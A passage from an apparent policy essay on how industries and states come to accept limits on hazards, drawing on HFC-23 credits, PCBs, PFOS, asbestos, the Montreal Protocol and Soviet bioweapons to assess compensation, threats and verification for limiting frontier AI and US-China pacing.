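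The case for paying the German lignite companies is weaker. Power stations in the European Union have to buy a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the price rose from about €25 in 2020 to more than €80 in 2022. At that price many lignite plants might have closed before 2038 without compensation. The European Commission investigated and eventually approved RWE's payment. For LEAG, it accepted an arrangement in which up to €550 million depends on whether the plants would still have been profitable. This protects taxpayers better than a fixed sum, but someone has to calculate what a closed power station would have earned.

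The termination payments for the SST avoided most of these problems, because Congress approved them only after it had cancelled the aircraft.

### HFC-23 and the reward for making a hazard

At worst, a payment encourages people to create more of the hazard. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a small amount of HFC-23, an extremely powerful greenhouse gas, and many used to release it into the air. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. A factory that destroyed its HFC-23 earned one carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

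Consider a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and sells it for €1,500 a tonne. These are round figures chosen for illustration.

| | By-product at 3% | By-product at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 30 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Credits for destroying it | 351,000 | 175,500 |
| Income from credits at €10 each | €3.51 million | €1.76 million |
| Cost of destruction at €0.50 a credit | €0.18 million | €0.09 million |
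| Income from selling HCFC-22 | €1.50 million | €1.50 million |

At a by-product rate of 3 per cent, the factory earns more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. If the company halved its waste, it would lose about €1.7 million. The credits also made it profitable to produce more HCFC-22, which itself damages the ozone layer and warms the climate.

Officials had foreseen some of this. They allowed credits only for older factories and limited the amount of HFC-23 each could claim for. Even so, some factories produced more of the gas while they could earn credits and less when they could not. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

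In the example, paying only the cost of destruction would have taken €0.18 million, but buyers of credits paid €3.51 million. The Multilateral Fund pays only incremental costs, and it does not pay to convert factories that installed their equipment after a fixed date. After that date, nobody can build a polluting factory in the hope of being paid to change it.

The Kigali Amendment now requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, without the credits. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries' declared emissions still do not match the amount scientists observe in the atmosphere. Governments asked for more analysis in November 2026. Such a gap is a problem for any scheme that pays for results, because the payer may be relying on the seller's own figures.

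### Offering states a share in AI

Proposals to limit frontier AI also have to win the consent of those who benefit from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations but let people keep using existing models. Like the Montreal Protocol, the plan combines rewards with a threat. Other countries could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and might face economic sanctions if they refused.

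Access to a leading model is an attractive form of payment because it costs the giver much less than it is worth to the recipient. A country that would need many billions of dollars to train such a model could use an existing one for the cost of running it. The arrangement also resembles the sharing of sealskins, since the countries would divide the benefits of an activity that the restriction still allowed.

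Chips that run a model can also help to train one, so a country given its own computing centre might gain the means to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring large groups of chips, which would reduce this risk. Access to a model hosted elsewhere is safer still, but the host can switch it off. A government that had given up its own training programme would then depend on a foreign power for something its economy needed, so it might ask for chips instead.

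It is also unclear who could pay the countries leading in AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under the plan. No other country could easily offer it something of equal value. Payment might bring in smaller states, but the United States and China would need some other reason to accept, such as fear of the technology or of each other.

### Windfalls and compensation for developers

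Another proposal would make the developers pay. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested a "windfall clause", in which companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Their example of such a profit was 1 per cent of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year. A company might agree because such profits seem unlikely when it signs and the promise improves its reputation.

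A windfall clause could reassure countries without leading AI companies that they would share in the gains. But it cannot finance a halt, because companies would pay only if AI development continued and their profits passed a very high threshold. It is better suited to pacing, which deliberately slows gains in capability without stopping development, because companies would keep earning money and might eventually reach the threshold.

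Developers and their investors would lose the most from a strict limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government could buy surplus chips at cost, rent computing centres for permitted work or repay part of what investors had spent. Taxpayers would probably have to pay for this, and the bill would be very large because the AI industry is so large. Many voters would also object to compensating wealthy investors for not building something dangerous, much as people today object to Britain's payments to slave owners.

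A promise of compensation could attract more developers. If governments offered to buy out every company able to train a model above some threshold, investors would have a reason to finance new companies. Setting a cut-off date for eligibility before the announcement would help, as it did for the Multilateral Fund, though investors might act on rumours of a buyout before that date.

The timing of payments also affects companies' incentive to get the limits relaxed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects organisations with a financial stake in AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, even if the danger remained. A company that had already received its whole payment would have nothing to lose by trying. An annual payment that stopped when the limits were relaxed would weaken this incentive. The United States accepted a similar obligation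 in 1911, when it promised $10,000 for each year without a seal harvest.

### The price of a gain that nobody has made

Compensation would be harder to agree on for frontier AI than for a coal plant, whose owners can show what it earned last year. The main value of frontier AI to its developers lies in future models, and people disagree widely about what those will be worth. Suppose a company will earn 1,000 if its next models succeed and nothing if they fail. An official who puts the chance of success at 10 per cent will offer 100, while investors who put it at 30 per cent will want 300. The people who have invested most are likely to be among the most optimistic, so an offer based on average opinion will usually look too low to them.

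Governments face the same uncertainty. Finke assumes that states would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. For a country with an annual output of $1 trillion, raising annual growth from 2 to 5 per cent would add about $2 trillion to its combined output over ten years. That is around 400 times the total governments have pledged to the Multilateral Fund since 1991. If the country saw only a one-in-four chance of this faster growth, it might still ask for $500 billion in compensation.

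A temporary limit costs less. If the faster growth began two years late, output would afterwards be about 5.6 per cent lower than without the delay. This is still a large loss, but a country might accept access to existing models as a reasonable part of the compensation.

These calculations leave out the danger that justifies the limit. If unrestricted development carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would also destroy the company or ruin the country, then accepting the limit means giving up less than a forecast of success suggests. A government that takes the danger seriously would lower its offer to account for this risk. A developer that doubts the danger will reject the reduction, so the two sides cannot agree on a price until they settle much of their disagreement about AI.

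## Accepting limits to avoid something worse

A government that cannot agree on compensation with a beneficiary, or does not want to pay it, can instead threaten the beneficiary with consequences for refusing a restriction. DuPont backed an international limit on CFCs in 1986 partly because it feared a stricter American one, and AI developers now face draft laws and investigations. Threats can also come from outside government, since a firm that keeps selling a hazardous product may face lawsuits, lose customers or be unable to get insurance.

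### How a threat changes the calculation

Rearranging the earlier inequality shows how strong a threat has to be. If C is everything the firm gets by consenting (S + R + T), the firm accepts when

B − C ≤ p(B − L)

The left-hand side is what consent costs the firm. The right-hand side is what the firm can expect to lose by refusing.

In the earlier example, B was 100, L was 20 and C was 54, so consent costs the firm 100 − 54 = 46. If the chance of an imposed rule is 0.5, refusal costs 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40 on average, and the firm fights. If an election or a new study raises the chance to 0.6, refusal costs 48 on average, and the firm accepts, even though its product, customers and prices haven't changed.

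Lawsuits work mainly by lowering B, because damages reduce the profit from carrying on. Suppose the chance of a rule stays at 0.5, but continued sales add 20 in expected damages. B falls to 80, so consent costs only 26, while refusal costs 0.5 × 60 = 30, and the firm now accepts. A boycott that cost the firm 20 would have the same effect. Damages for past sales leave the choice unchanged, because the firm owes them whether or not it stops. They reduce both sides of the original inequality equally.

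Insurance normally turns a small chance of a huge loss into a yearly premium. But in the 1950s American insurers would insure a nuclear power station for no more than $60 million, and reactor makers told Congress that they would not risk their companies on losses above that. In 1957 Congress removed the threat with the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Fear of liability can therefore restrain an industry only if legislators leave the liability in place.

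### Monsanto and PCBs

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) resist fire and conduct almost no electricity, which made them useful in transformers and other electrical equipment. Manufacturers also put them in paint, sealants and copying paper. Monsanto made nearly all of the American supply. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding PCBs in wildlife, and in 1968 rice oil contaminated with PCBs poisoned more than 1,000 people in Japan.

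One stated aim of a committee that Monsanto set up in 1969 was to "permit continued sales and profits". The company then gave up the uses of PCBs that were hardest to defend and kept its largest market. By 1972 it was selling PCBs only for enclosed electrical equipment, although no federal law yet required this.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, reports in *Managing and Mitigating the U.S. PCB Litigation Risk* that Monsanto also made customers who wanted further bulk supplies promise to cover its legal costs. Six customers, which accounted for about 93 per cent of PCB sales, signed. This is good evidence that Monsanto expected lawsuits. But the agreements also made it safer for the company to keep selling PCBs, because they passed much of the cost of any lawsuits to its customers.

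In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act by 360 votes to 35 in the House and 73 to 6 in the Senate. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that PCBs were the only chemicals the Act named. The Act limited their manufacture to closed systems after one year and banned it after two.

Bayer states that Monsanto "voluntarily ceased" PCB production in 1977, two years before the ban. The EPA issued the final regulations in April 1979 (EPA, 1979), but Congress had already set the deadline when Monsanto stopped. Monsanto accepted the limits of the early 1970s, but when it ended production completely, it was mostly complying early with a law it had little hope of reversing.

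Claims continued after the exit. In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay $650 million to settle with about 2,500 local governments, which alleged that PCBs had contaminated their stormwater systems. It has also settled with 15 states and Washington, D.C.

### 3M's withdrawal from PFOS

PFOS is one of thousands of very durable chemicals called per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which repel water, oil and stains. 3M used PFOS chemistry in its Scotchgard stain repellents and in firefighting foam. In May 2000 the company announced that it would largely phase out production by the end of the year (3M, 2000). The affected products made up about 2 per cent of its annual sales of nearly $16 billion.

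The company's reasons are disputed. Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, argues that the EPA could not realistically have banned the chemical. To ban a substance already on sale, the agency had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and consider its benefits, its substitutes and the economic consequences of a ban. The EPA had tried to ban an existing substance almost completely under this part of the law only once. It issued a rule against asbestos in 1989, after nearly ten years of work and a 45,000-page record, but a court struck the rule down.

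Higgins also thinks liability was a minor motive, because people's exposure to PFOS was far below the doses that had harmed animals. He concludes that 3M mainly wanted to do the right thing and protect its reputation for environmental responsibility.

EPA officials gave a different account at the time. They said they had pressed 3M to act and would have taken steps to remove the product if it had not, according to a newspaper report reproduced in a 3M employee's email to colleagues, *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version* (Sloan, 2000). In a company study, most of the offspring of rats that received about 3.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight died within four days. The employee was unimpressed by this result and calculated that someone of his weight would have to eat a third of a gram a day to get the same dose.

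Both accounts of the EPA's threat could be right. The agency might have lost in court, but it could still have hurt 3M badly by publicly calling a chemical in carpets and popcorn bags toxic. 3M could have feared that such an announcement would drive away customers, even if it didn't expect a ban.

Higgins's generous view of 3M's motives is harder to accept. He relied partly on interviews with a company representative and an EPA official, and later evidence counts against his view. 3M paid the EPA about $1.5 million in 2006 over violations of the Toxic Substances Control Act, including late reports of substantial risks. Documents that Minnesota released in 2018 showed that outside scientists had alerted 3M in 1975 to a similar chemical in the blood of the general public.

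### The end of PFAS production and the settlements

3M kept making other PFAS for more than 20 years. 3M (2022) announced in December 2022 that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, citing "accelerating regulatory trends" and changing expectations. Chemistry World's *3M pledges to exit PFAS manufacturing* put the products' annual sales at about $1.3 billion. This time the threat of regulation was easy to see, since Maine had already passed a law against most products with added PFAS and several European governments were preparing to propose restrictions on the whole family of chemicals.

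3M reports that it stopped manufacturing PFAS by its deadline. 3M's *Information and related resources* acknowledges that some 3M products still contain PFAS, often in parts from other manufacturers, such as batteries and circuit boards. ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), a critical review by an environmental group, puts the number of such products in the thousands. Star Tribune's *3M on track to quit making PFAS this year* pointed out that 3M had originally promised to "exit" manufacturing but only to "work to discontinue" the use of PFAS.

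The lawsuits have cost much more than the lost sales. Claims Journal's *3M Commits Nearly $7.4 Billion to Settle PFAS-Related Claims* (2026) lists three settlements:

| Year | Claims | Amount | Payment period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Water utilities | Up to $12.5 billion | 13 years |
| 2025 | Claims in New Jersey | Charge of about $285 million | 25 years |
| 2026 | 115,000 to 120,000 personal injury claims | $7.35 billion | Nine years |

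These come to about $20 billion, more than 60 times the annual sales that 3M gave up in 2000. 3M did not admit liability in the 2026 settlement. According to MPR News' *3M to pay $7 billion to settle ‘forever chemicals’ firefighting foam claims* (2026), the company maintains that the injury claims relate mainly to chemicals it phased out in the early 2000s. The early phase-out presumably kept the bill from growing further, but it could not cancel what 3M already owed.

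The size of the settlements does not prove that 3M feared them in 2000. If the company had foreseen settlements of anything like $20 billion, it would have had a strong reason to leave much sooner.

### Asbestos makers and the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that causes lung disease and cancer when inhaled, usually decades later. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, had evidence of the danger by the 1930s. In 1935 the president of another manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Both companies kept selling asbestos for decades.

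In 1973 a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers liable for failing to warn an insulation worker of the danger, and thousands of similar suits followed. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy protection on 26 August 1982 with about 16,500 suits pending. Its assets exceeded its recorded debts by about $1 billion, but it expected asbestos claims to cost at least $2 billion. It emerged from bankruptcy in 1988 after setting up a trust to compensate victims. By 1995 the trust could pay only a tenth of the value of each claim.

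American asbestos consumption fell by more than 90 per cent between 1973 and 1990. New workplace rules and public fear contributed, but lawsuits were a major reason the product left the market before the EPA could defend a ban in court. The agency banned the last form of asbestos in American use only in 2024, after Congress had strengthened the law.

### Why Monsanto and 3M left earlier

Knowledge of the harm does not explain the difference. Johns-Manville had the strongest evidence that its product was killing people, and it held out the longest. That knowledge may have made withdrawing the product harder, since managers could expect victims' lawyers to present a withdrawal as an admission.

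The range of other products each company sold explains more. PFOS accounted for 2 per cent of 3M's sales, and Monsanto also sold plastics, fibres and farm chemicals. Johns-Manville had built its business on asbestos, which it mined as well as sold, so it would have lost a larger share of its business by consenting to restriction. But by the 1970s it also made fibreglass insulation, so it had at least one alternative.

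The effect of past liability probably depended on timing. By the time lawyers began to win asbestos cases, most of the exposure that would ruin Johns-Manville had already happened, so stopping then would have saved the company much less than stopping in 1935. 3M stopped making PFOS before it faced many claims, when it could still present its decision as a precaution.

Very large debts can also weaken the deterrent effect of further lawsuits. Suppose a company worth 1,000 already owes 1,500 for past harm. If another year's sales add 200 in damages, the owners lose nothing more, because the existing claims exceed the company's value. Instead, each victim receives a smaller share. Liability deters best when the firm can still pay and most of its potential victims have not yet been harmed.

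Differences in how easily victims could prove their cases probably mattered too. Asbestos is the main cause of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so a diagnosis is evidence of asbestos exposure. In 2000, no disease was linked as closely to PFOS. With only three companies to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these differences mattered.

### Whether leaving under threat is acceptance

Some people would call these exits coercion. In their view, a firm that stops because it fears something worse has not consented, and counting it among those that accepted restriction makes consent look more common than it is.

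But a firm under pressure still accepts a restriction, as defined here, if it could have fought instead. 3M could have fought in 2000, and on Higgins's reading of the law it had a good chance of winning. Monsanto could have kept selling PCBs for other uses in 1971, but by 1977 Congress had decided the matter. Johns-Manville resisted until it filed for bankruptcy. Liability is not a restriction in the sense used here, but the company's case is much closer to defeat than to acceptance.

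The objection is stronger when a threat is almost certain to come true, because the firm then has little left to fight for and its acceptance is hard to distinguish from surrender. Consent given under threat may also be temporary, but 3M's withdrawals have lasted, perhaps because a company that has closed its plants and told its customers to look elsewhere cannot easily start again.

### Voluntary limits and self-regulation

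A firm can also offer a limit of its own so that legislators see less need to impose one. It will not willingly offer a limit that costs it more than p(B − L). In the example, that maximum is 40 when the chance of a rule is 0.5 and 8 when the chance is 0.1.

In January 2006 the EPA asked eight companies to cut releases of PFOA, a PFAS used in making Teflon, by 95 per cent within four years. The Los Angeles Times article *EPA Calls for End to Releases of Chemical in Teflon Process* (2006) described the effort as voluntary but said all eight were expected to comply. Only weeks earlier, DuPont had agreed to a settlement of more than $16 million with the EPA for failing to report what it knew about PFOA's risks. The companies eventually met the programme's goals, but DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS, which later turned up in North Carolina's drinking water.

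The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had less pressure behind it. American companies adopted it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance, but in its first decade the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking that promise.

In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the effort to improve. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a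 factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable factories outside the programme. Neither study can rule out that Responsible Care also influenced companies that never joined.

Companies appear to limit themselves more when they expect new laws. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but these states may also differ in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

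Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. They reported in 2010 that factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Managers who sign only to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed, so regulators have reason to keep inspecting after they get a promise.

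## Assurance that rivals will stop too

When Hoechst and Solvay agreed to give up CFCs, they wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. A firm that stops alone can lose customers to competitors that continue, and the hazard may hardly shrink. States have similar fears about weapons and other strategic technologies. A beneficiary can therefore want a common limit and still refuse to act first.

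### Two games

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or continue. The payoffs in the tables are invented, and A's is listed first. The first table shows an assurance game.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A continues | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

A does better by stopping if B stops (a payoff of 10 rather than 8) and by continuing if B continues (6 rather than 0). A wants to do whatever it expects B to do, so the two may both stop or both continue, depending on what each believes about the other.

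The next table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A continues | 12, 0 | 6, 6 |

Now A does better by continuing, whether B stops (12 against 10) or continues (6 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 6, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both stopped. Exchanging promises to stop does not help, because A gains most by breaking its promise while B keeps its own.

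The games differ only in the payoff for continuing while the other side stops. Anything that brings this payoff below 10 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of 4 would do this, and evidence that the technology endangers its owner might too. A payment of more than 2 to each side that stops would have the same effect by raising the payoff for stopping.

Quick detection can also provide assurance. Suppose B discovers A's cheating a quarter of the way through an agreement and then resumes with no lasting disadvantage. A gets 12 for a quarter of the time and 6 for the rest, an average of 7.5, which is less than the 10 it would have had by complying. B averages 4.5, rather than the 0 it would get if the cheating went undetected.

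In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other does, but needs confidence that the other will. For example, stopping might be worth 10 to A if B also stops and 0 if B continues, while continuing is worth 8 if B stops and 6 if B continues. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, the expected value of stopping is 10q and that of continuing is 8q + 6(1 − q), so A stops only if q is at least 0.75. If stopping alone were worth 4 instead of 0, a probability of 0.5 would be enough. If it were worth 7, A would stop whatever B did and would need no assurance.

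### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make it costly to stay out of the treaty. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries that had not joined. Later bans covered CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

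The treaty also protected countries that ratified early, because it could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. If two blocs each used 30 per cent of the world's CFCs, the treaty could hardly start without both, because nearly every other country would have to join if either was missing. A higher threshold would have given more assurance, but it would have let a single large country block the treaty.

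Europe and the United States argued over whether to limit CFC production or consumption. The European Community exported about a third of its CFCs, while American producers sold mostly at home. A limit on production alone would have protected Europe's export markets, because American firms could have competed for them only by selling less to their own customers. The United States preferred to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, which would let firms make more for export. The treaty limited both but allowed some extra production, mainly to supply developing countries. DuPont therefore had some assurance that ICI and Atochem would not take its markets while it cut back.

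In Barrett's analysis, the trade restrictions and the threshold worked together. Suppose a country saves 20 units a year by staying out but loses 1 unit a year in trade for every member. It has no reason to join a treaty with ten members, but it gains by joining one with 30. The threshold kept the first countries from being bound until the treaty had enough members for an outsider's trade losses to exceed its savings. Barrett also thinks the threat to restrict trade was credible, even though countries often hurt themselves by doing so, because the restrictions kept CFC production from moving outside the treaty and members wanted to prevent that. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, apparently joined largely because of the restrictions.

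Some critics doubt that the main countries needed a penalty. Cass Sunstein cites a 1988 EPA estimate that the treaty's limits would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had applied the limits alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had already cut their CFC emissions further than the treaty required, which suggests that those countries were acting in their own interest.

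The critics are probably right about the richest countries, but the EPA's figures describe the whole country's interest, not DuPont's. DuPont could still have lost sales to ICI under a limit that saved American lives. The United States could have gained by stopping alone, while DuPont, its largest producer, faced something closer to an assurance game. The trade restrictions mattered more for countries that expected to gain less from a thicker ozone layer, and some of those countries also needed payment.

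### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention had no such penalties. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and about a year later its leaders set up Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people, and that the whole programme had about 60,000 at its height. Scientists worked on plague, smallpox and strains of bacteria that resisted antibiotics. By Alibek's account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came, whereas General Wheeler had measured the American stockpile in pounds.

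The first strong public sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that Matthew Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 he led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

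The outside world learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts were evasive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued after the treaty.

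The Convention gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. It also allowed research for protection and other peaceful purposes, and a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can use much of the same equipment to grow them for weapons. The Soviet Union could keep plants ready to start production, so it did not need a large permanent stockpile that a satellite or an informer might find. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

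Alibek recalls that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States. If Soviet leaders also thought the American programme was continuing, the two countries may have been in an assurance game that failed because the Soviet Union could not see that the United States had stopped. But that belief also suited everyone whose career depended on the Soviet programme. A government that wanted reassurance could have asked for inspections, and the Soviet Union generally resisted them, so its leaders may simply have wanted an advantage.

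### Whether the United States lost by stopping

The United States was less safe than it believed. It had little idea how large the Soviet programme was and no adequate defence against some of the agents. Having fewer weapons specialists may also have made it harder for its analysts to interpret evidence of the programme.

Keeping its own biological weapons would probably not have helped the United States. The Soviet scientists Alibek describes thought the United States still had a programme, and this did not deter them. An American biological arsenal would not have protected anyone from plague, and the United States could still have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. Admiral Vannoy had warned in 1969 that a strict nuclear treaty might one day remove that option, but no such treaty came. In the tables' terms, stopping alone was worth about 7 to the United States. Nixon could therefore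 accept a treaty that nobody could verify, and the Soviet violation harmed the United States much less than it would have if biological weapons had been decisive.

### How far American firms can slow down alone

Few people involved in AI policy think falling behind in AI would be so harmless. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing the development of frontier AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts his argument that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead, and Amodei believes China could then dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

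The American lead over China is short. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. With a seven-month lead, the other five to 17 months would have to come from extending the lead or from an agreement with China. Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks that safety would take many years of slower progress, so an agreement is probably essential.

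Opponents of pacing think even a short delay is too risky. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would harm American chances of both. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded one Chinese family, Qwen, three billion times in six months.

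Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in models matters less than the lead in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart but would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power. If the two had equally good models, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with under a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety or for serving customers.

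The argument is weaker if China pools its resources. If China puts its one unit of computing power into a single project, while four American companies split nine units equally, each company has only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. The argument also depends on American controls on chip exports continuing to work. Still, Parrack makes a good case that the United States could slow down for longer than its lead in models suggests, because it could catch up if it had to.

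Bauschard questions whether there is a single lead, since one country might have the best model while the other had more robots, factories and electricity. A few months' advantage on a test also does not win a war. This makes the loss from stopping alone smaller than Amodei fears, at least for now. But if AI systems soon speed up the development of their successors, as Amodei expects, a small lead could grow quickly. The earlier calculation about detection assumed that the honest side could resume with no lasting disadvantage. That assumption fails if a few months of cheating could produce a permanent lead, because detection would then come too late.

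### Which game the United States and China are in

Much depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. Suppose continuing alone is worth 12 if all goes well, but carries some chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 40 for the winner. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss is 2, so continuing alone is worth 10, the same as joint restraint. Above that, each side does better to stop if the other stops, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Each side would still fear being the only one to stop, since a disaster caused by the other would reach it as well.

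A shared sense of danger would not be enough if the agreement left one side permanently behind. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a limit that binds both countries, a threat similar to the Montreal Protocol's penalty for countries that stayed out.

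Amodei wants to slow China as well as reach an agreement with it. In the September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The two aims conflict because chip controls, which let American companies slow down for longer on their own, also make an offer of joint restraint look like an attempt to lock in an advantage. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out, and tempt it to act while it still could.

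The same logic applies to individual researchers. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese developer DeepSeek and expects AI to surpass his own skills within about a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or held up training, other companies' models "would develop all the same". He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. A promise by American companies to slow down would address only the first of these reasons to carry on.

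Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In an assurance game, making a sacrifice first can raise the other side's confidence, but in a prisoner's dilemma it gives the other side a few months' advantage. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

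### What the two governments put in writing

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they published nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage limits what either country may build. Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to the official account in People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

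The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had advised beforehand against expecting a treaty, but said the two sides should start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American delegation. In June he had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). New American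 curbs on AI chips were straining relations (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not change the incentives to race. The military promise to leave decisions to people would not slow the training of new models even if both sides kept it, and neither side could easily check whether a person had really made a decision.

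### Verification and exit in proposed treaties

A limit on training should be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Governments would look for hidden chips using intelligence, records of power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous access to the large computing centres.

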